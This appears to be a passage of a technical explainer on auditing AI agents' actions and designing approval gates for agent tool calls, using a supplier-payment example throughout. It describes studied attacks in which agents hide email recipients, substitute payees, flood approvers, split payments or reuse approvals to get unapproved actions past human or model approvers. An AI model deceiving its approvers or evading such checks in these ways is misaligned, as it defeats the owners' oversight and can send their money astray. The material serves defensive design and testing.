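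An auditor should also take a snapshot before running any other tool on the replayed system, because that tool could change the result of the comparison. The benchmark's own checker changed which database the export program read, so if Liu and Lu had exported the databases after running it, the number of passes would have fallen from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58.

### What a mismatch or a match proves

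A mismatch proves only that the replay and the record differ in a field the auditor compared. When the model's answers come from the record, the likely causes are changed code, hidden state, a gap in the recording or an edited record, and the mismatch isn't evidence that the model chose differently. The auditor should find the first difference and check it for these causes before looking at later differences.

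A match with recorded responses is partly circular. Suppose somebody edits the record so that the lookup for "northwind" returns another account. The replay will use the edited answer, make the recorded payment and still match. The match shows that the program and the record are consistent, but the auditor needs other evidence that the lookup really returned that account.

If a live re-run produces the same action, the agent can repeat that action under the tested conditions, but the action may still be wrong. For example, one rule in *DFAH-Bench* required escalation for any difference of at least 1,000 cents. When the difference was 2,000 cents, the model Granite broke this rule in all three runs by choosing to investigate instead of escalating.

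A single mismatch in a live replay could be ordinary variation, so Shah's system reports the rate at which replayed actions match the recorded ones. To look for the cause of a failure, the system makes the agent choose again at one step, continues the run many times, and measures how often the bad outcome returns. Choosing again at an early step also changes everything after it, so Shah looks for the last step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference.

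Suppose letting the agent choose again at the supplier lookup prevents half of the wrong payments, but letting it choose again at the payment step prevents none. The lookup is then the place to investigate, even though the payment did the damage. Shah tested the method on small artificial examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real incidents is uncertain.

### Near misses in ordinary variation

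When an agent's actions vary a lot between runs, an action that almost matches the recorded one is harder to notice. Suppose an auditor accepts any replay in which at least 90% of the actions match. If a run has 40 actions and only the payee of one payment differs, 97.5% of the actions match and the replay passes.

Averages can also hide a missing action. In the earlier records included in *DFAH-Bench*, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 99.625% agreement on both decisions and tool sequences. Yet in one case, all eight runs recorded a decision to fix an error automatically, but one never called the tool that applies the fix. The opposite pattern in another case cancelled out the gap. Khatchadourian recommends listing every case where the decisions agree but the paths differ, then looking at the fields that changed.

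Such differences are easier to judge against a measured baseline for each field. The auditor can replay trusted runs from the state just before a payment and count how often the payee, amount and memo change. If the memo changes often but the payee never changes in 200 independent replays, the payee's true rate of change is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A different payee in the audited run then needs an explanation, even if everything else matches. The baseline must use the same model version and settings as the audited run. It shouldn't include the runs under suspicion, because if the agent often paid the wrong supplier in those runs, the error would look normal.

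Failing to reproduce a bad action is weak evidence that the agent is safe. If an agent pays the wrong supplier in 2% of its runs, there is about an 82% chance that it will pay the right one in all of ten independent replays.

### Protecting the record

All these comparisons depend on a complete record. Khatchadourian tested this by deleting tool calls from the records of 48 executions. The repeated records still agreed perfectly, because they all lacked the same calls. A check for required tool names flagged only 24 of the damaged records, since the tools were optional in the other cases. Comparing each record with a second one, made by the program that ran the tools, flagged all 48. But both records came from the same process, so an action that bypassed that process could be missing from both.

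Omissions also happen by accident. An early version of NovaFabric appeared to record runs successfully while leaving its logs of network calls, file changes and human approvals empty. The evaluation found the fault by comparing each record with a list of the kinds of evidence the run should have produced.

A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. In a simple version, each entry includes a digest of the entry before it. If someone changes the payee in an old entry, that entry's digest no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later digests, so the log also needs signatures and outside witnesses who keep copies of its latest digest. NovaFabric's tests detected an edited field, a removed seal and an altered timestamp.

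A valid signature doesn't prove that a record is true. *NovaFabric* acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that the seal can't restore events the recorder missed. The October release reports separately whether a timestamp is intact and whether a trusted authority issued it, because anyone can create a certificate and use it to sign a timestamp showing any time they choose.

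An auditor can rely less on the agent's operator by getting evidence from the service that received the call. *NovaFabric* describes a design in which that service signs its own receipt. For a payment, the auditor can ask the bank for a statement, which shows the account that received the money even if the agent's recorder missed the call.

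## Matching an executed action to the one approved

An auditor reads the bank's statement after the money has gone, but an approval gate has to compare a call with the approved one before the call runs. The gate's dangerous error is a false match, which lets an unapproved call run.

### A code tied to payee and amount

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies a matching rule of this kind to online payments. A bank that asks a payer to authenticate a payment must show the payer the amount and the payee. The resulting authentication code must be specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes (Article 5), and the bank may accept it only once (Article 4). In the payment example, these rules stop the wrong payee in (c), the wrong amount in (d), the repeat in (e) and each half of (f), but allow the reworded memo in (b).

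The regulation doesn't specify how a bank identifies the payee. Because some hardware tokens have no letter keys, somebody asked whether a code could cover only the digits of an account number. The European Banking Authority replied in *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* that a code may cover part of the account number, or none of it, as long as a change of payee still invalidates the code. If two accounts share the part the code covers, the code can't distinguish them, so the bank has to keep the original order and compare the full account number.

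For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees. If the owner approves 1,000 euros for Northwind and 200 for a courier, and somebody swaps the amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code that covers only those would still be valid. A gate for agents should therefore tie the approval of a batch to the payee and amount of each payment.

### Binding an approval to the whole call

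Sending an email or deleting a file involves no payee or amount. Kodathala and colleagues extend the rule to every argument of a call. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition, and approval of a whole session fails the second.

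To test this idea, they built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which runs on a different machine from the agent. It handles a payment in five steps:

1. The agent sends the call, with an explanation if it has one. The gateway puts the call into canonical form and adds the kind of effect, every recipient, the user, the session and an expiry time. The result is the effect descriptor. The explanation is not part of it.
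2. A policy allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier.
3. The gateway builds an approval card from the descriptor and shows it on the owner's phone.
4. If the owner agrees, a passkey (a private key held on the phone) signs a value computed from the descriptor's digest, the approval's identifier and a nonce.
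5. The agent asks again, quoting the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor.

The gateway puts the values for step 4 into a JSON object, each under its own name. If it joined them end to end, identifier 12 with nonce 3 would give the same text as identifier 1 with nonce 23, and one signature could be valid for two approvals.

The gateway runs the stored descriptor, so nothing the agent sends after approval can change the payment. If the agent resubmits arguments with a different digest, the gateway refuses the call.

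Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on security protocols over any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that an action that needs approval runs only if the owner approved it, under three assumptions:

- The owner decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register the first passkey.
- The page that shows the card is honest.

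Tamarin found an attack when any one of these was missing. The third is necessary because a phone doesn't display the value that its passkey signs, so the owner has to trust the page.

### What the approver sees

Binding doesn't protect an owner who approved a misleading description. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a hidden copy to another address and described the email accurately except for the copy. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the request when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read the gateway's card.

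The card's rules each restore something that a description or a careless display can leave out.

| What the approver's view left out | Remedy on the card |
|---|---|
| A recipient in a less obvious field | The title lists every recipient |
| Characters that don't show on a screen | The card marks and counts them |
| The difference between two values that look alike, such as a true/false value and the word "true" | The card quotes each value and gives its type |
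| The fact that the agent chose an argument's name | Those names appear in a section of their own |

Another approach is to compute a digest of the card itself. In *Approval cards*, from the Bernstein documentation, the digest covers every field the approver saw, and the gate rejects a decision that contains a different digest or arrives too late. This establishes which text the approver accepted but not whether that text describes the call, so the program still has to build the card from the call rather than from the agent's account of it.

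### Fifteen models and no people

Some agents already send their approval requests to a model, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. The first rate was low mostly because the descriptions left out information. No model caught the requests with hidden recipients, false descriptions or padded text, because the text it read contained nothing to object to.

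The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, with rates from 0% to 39% depending on the model. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited placeholders in the test material where a real message would have had text. These placeholders appeared in the card but not in the description. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

With the card, the models did worst when the agent had visibly substituted a value. They caught 88% of these cases, and some accepted a wrong value because it looked plausible, as "Northwind-2" does. An approver who doesn't know the supplier's correct name has nothing to compare it with, so the card should also show that the company has never paid this account before. ASU's card does this for new recipients.

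None of the tests used human approvers. The rest of the evidence comes from simulated approvers whose error rates the researchers chose. One simulated approver compared whatever it saw with the user's task. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of 609 attacks succeeded against this approver if the agent wrote the card, and 3% if the gateway wrote it. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. For that approver, the gateway's card was no improvement until the researchers removed the explanation, which lowered the attack success rate from 54% to 5%. The 15 models mostly ignored the explanation. Nobody has measured which kind of approver people resemble, so leaving the explanation off payment cards is safer.

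Showing only the payee and amount, as the European rule requires, also let more attacks through. When the agent described the action honestly, a simulated approver who saw only those two fields approved 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for one who saw the full card. The difference came from emails and other actions whose danger lay in a field the approver couldn't see.

Without limits, an agent that flooded a simulated approver with requests always got approval. ASU allows one open card per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, floods still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, though the exact figures depend on the assumed error rates.

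Using a separate phone made no measurable difference. A card from trusted code on the agent's own machine did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But none of the tests included an attack on that machine's display, which is when a separate phone should help.

### Using an approval once

To stop (e), the gate needs a record of which approvals it has used. Kodathala and colleagues audited the approval features of ten agent frameworks, and in five of those features an approval worked a second time after somebody restored an earlier saved state of the run. The framework had kept the record in the run's own state, so restoring the earlier state erased the record and made the approval usable again. The remedy is to keep the record outside the run and give each approval its own nonce and expiry time.

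The audit also tested whether the approved arguments were the ones that ran. Of the eight features where this could be measured, three passed, one partly passed and four failed. In the four that failed, the framework executed whatever arguments the paused run or later code supplied. OpenAI's Agents SDK, which passed, ties each call's identifier to a single set of arguments and rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ.

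If a gate marks an approval as used only after the payment succeeds, a lost response leaves the approval open and a retry can pay twice. *Agenra*, a language for agents' permissions, instead uses up the permit for an exact call before the tool runs, even if the call then fails. After a network fault, the owner may have to approve the payment again, but can first check with the bank whether the money went out.

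Agenra requires new approval when the same content has a new identifier, and this rule also applies to these permits. In its example, an agent is allowed to send Alice the public parts of a confidential report. Different operations can produce identical text, but only one of them might actually remove the private parts. For an amount of 1,200, the rule would mostly lead to unnecessary approval requests. It makes more sense for the account number, which could come from either the address book or an incoming email.

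Microsoft chose a similar design for its Agent Governance Toolkit in an architecture decision record, ADR 0030, which it accepted on 11 June 2026. According to Kodathala and colleagues, this design ties each approval to a digest of the whole action, lets each approval be used only once, refuses the action if a check fails, and doesn't accept a language model's output as human approval. They ran Microsoft's code and found that it rejected arguments changed after approval.

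The tests also found two gaps in the toolkit. It writes decimal numbers in Python's format, so three of five sample numbers would give a different digest in a checker written in another language. An approved action containing such a number would wrongly fail the match and not run. The toolkit also opened 50 approval requests without limit, because its design leaves flood control to the surrounding software.

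Owners can answer a request on more than one device, and the answers may conflict. In the design of OpenClaw, an agent program, only the first answer counts, and a timeout or restart leads to refusal. A gate should also block an action if it can't record the approval. Code in the web publishing system TYPO3 instead logged a warning and continued, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) replaces this with a check that stops the call.

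None of the ten frameworks produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft from a single company, proposes a format for one, in which the approver uses their own key to sign the action's digest, a nonce and a period of validity. An auditor with such a receipt could check what that key had signed without trusting the agent's operator.

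### Changes between approval and execution

To catch (g), the gate has to compare part of the state as well as the call. Teaching slides from UT Austin show how to do this for a course quiz. Just before the approved action runs, the program rechecks that the file is unchanged, that no student has attempted the quiz, and that the message would still go to the same recipient. If anything differs, the program stops and prepares a new request. The approval also expires after 15 minutes, which leaves less time for the state to change.

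For payments, the descriptor and the card should include the account number that the payee's name resolves to. ASU similarly resolves file paths by following links to the actual file. Attacks that redirected a link after approval succeeded every time against approvals that weren't tied to the call and never against ASU.

Just before paying, the gateway can look up "northwind" again. If the account has changed, the gateway should ask the owner, because the supplier may have moved to a new bank or somebody may have tampered with the address book. The gateway should then give the payment tool the account number instead of the name, so that no lookup happens after the check.

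Banks in the EU will soon have to check that a payee's name and account identifier match, and refuse the payment if they don't, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. The EU Council published the final compromise texts of the new rules on 23 April 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026). This check would stop (g) if the new account belongs to someone with a different name, but not if the company's own records now contain the new holder's name as well.

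### Standing approvals

An owner who has approved the same payment ten times may want to approve it permanently. A standing approval ("allow calls like this") is a deliberately loose matching rule. It approves every action in a class, so the owner has to know which other actions the class includes.

European law allows several such classes. After a payer puts Northwind on a list of trusted payees, the bank may skip the code for payments of any amount to Northwind, which would let (d) through. For a series of payments with the same amount and payee, only the first needs a code. The bank may also skip the code for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as earlier ones total no more than 100 euros. The current payment doesn't count towards that total, so four payments of 30 euros can go out before the fifth needs a code. The payer needs a code to create or change the list of trusted payees.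 Agents' permissions should work the same way, so that an agent can't widen its own class.

Agents' standing rules can be exact, match a prefix, or match a pattern:

- **An exact rule** accepts one call any number of times. OpenClaw's "allow always" approvals for commands are close to this. Kodathala and colleagues found that they cover the parsed arguments and the working folder. The folder matters because the same delete command removes different files in another folder.
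- **A prefix rule** accepts every call that starts in a certain way and ignores the rest. If it compares characters, a rule for "northwind" also accepts "northwind-2". Comparing whole arguments fixes this, but the later arguments stay free.
- **A pattern rule** sets a condition for each argument, such as a fixed payee and a maximum amount.

Even a rule that requires an exact match checks only the command's text. A command that runs a project's tests runs whatever the test files contain at that moment, and a coding agent can usually edit those files, so the same command can do something different after it is approved. The approval gate can include a digest of the files in the approval or run the command where it can't do damage.

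ASU's standing approvals are narrow pattern rules. The gateway builds each one from a call the owner has just approved. A later call must have the same recipient and account, and can differ only in the amount, up to a cap, and in free text of limited length. Each rule applies to one tool in one session and has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry time.

Standing approvals make careless decisions more harmful. In one simulated attack, the agent tried to use an approval given for one recipient to act on a different one. Offering standing approvals lowered the attack's success rate from 20% to 0% with an approver who read the main fields of the card, but raised it from 30% to 70% with one who often approved without reading.

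Widening a standing approval can block an action it previously allowed. This example adapts one from *Agenra* to payments. An owner permits one payment to a courier and then one to Northwind, and the program uses the first permission that fits. The owner later widens the first permission to cover either company. If the agent pays Northwind first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission allows a second payment to Northwind but none to the courier.

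Agenra's theorem gives a condition under which every sequence of calls that worked before a change in permissions still works afterward. Each use of an old permission must have a matching use under the new ones, and the counts of remaining uses must continue to correspond. The computer-checked proof holds for runs of any length. It assumes that calls run one at a time and that tools return the same results under both sets of permissions. On 51 test changes, the checks approved all 21 that kept the old sequences working and none of the other 30.

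A change can meet the theorem's condition and still permit new actions. For example, raising a limit from one send to two meets the condition but also permits a second approved send, which for a payment would be (e). Anyone who widens a permission therefore needs to check separately what it newly allows.

### The payment example under five rules

The table compares two single-use approvals with three standing ones. The prefix rule accepts any text that begins with `send_payment(payee="northwind`. The pattern rule accepts dollar payments to exactly "northwind", with any memo, until they total $1,200 in a month. Every rule compares the payee's name as written. "Asks" means the owner gets a new request.

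| Variant | Payee and amount, once | All arguments, once | Exact rule | Prefix rule | Pattern rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Other order, 1200.00 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Asks | Runs |
| (b) Memo reworded | Runs | Asks | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| (c) Payee "northwind-2" | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| (d) Amount 12000 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| (e) Identical call again | Asks | Asks | Runs | Runs | Asks |
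| (f) Two calls of 600 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| (g) Address book changed | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The prefix rule accepts every dangerous variant but requires approval again for (a), which is harmless, because the rule depends on the order in which the agent writes its arguments. None of the rules stops (g) unless the gate compares account numbers.

The pattern rule accepts (f) because the owner has agreed to 1,200 dollars for Northwind in any number of payments. Splitting does harm when a policy checks only payments above some amount, since each piece can stay below it. In the tests of ASU, splitting always succeeded when nothing added up the pieces, and never did when the gateway also limited the total over ten minutes. Payment mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which let an agent buy things within a budget, also need a running total. The protocol's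 code checks each payment against the budget, but the developer has to store and add up the earlier ones. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget will both go through even if their total exceeds it.

Unlike the exact rule, a monthly total also distinguishes regular bills from accidental repeats. The first 1,200-dollar payment each month runs, and a second in the same month is referred to the owner.
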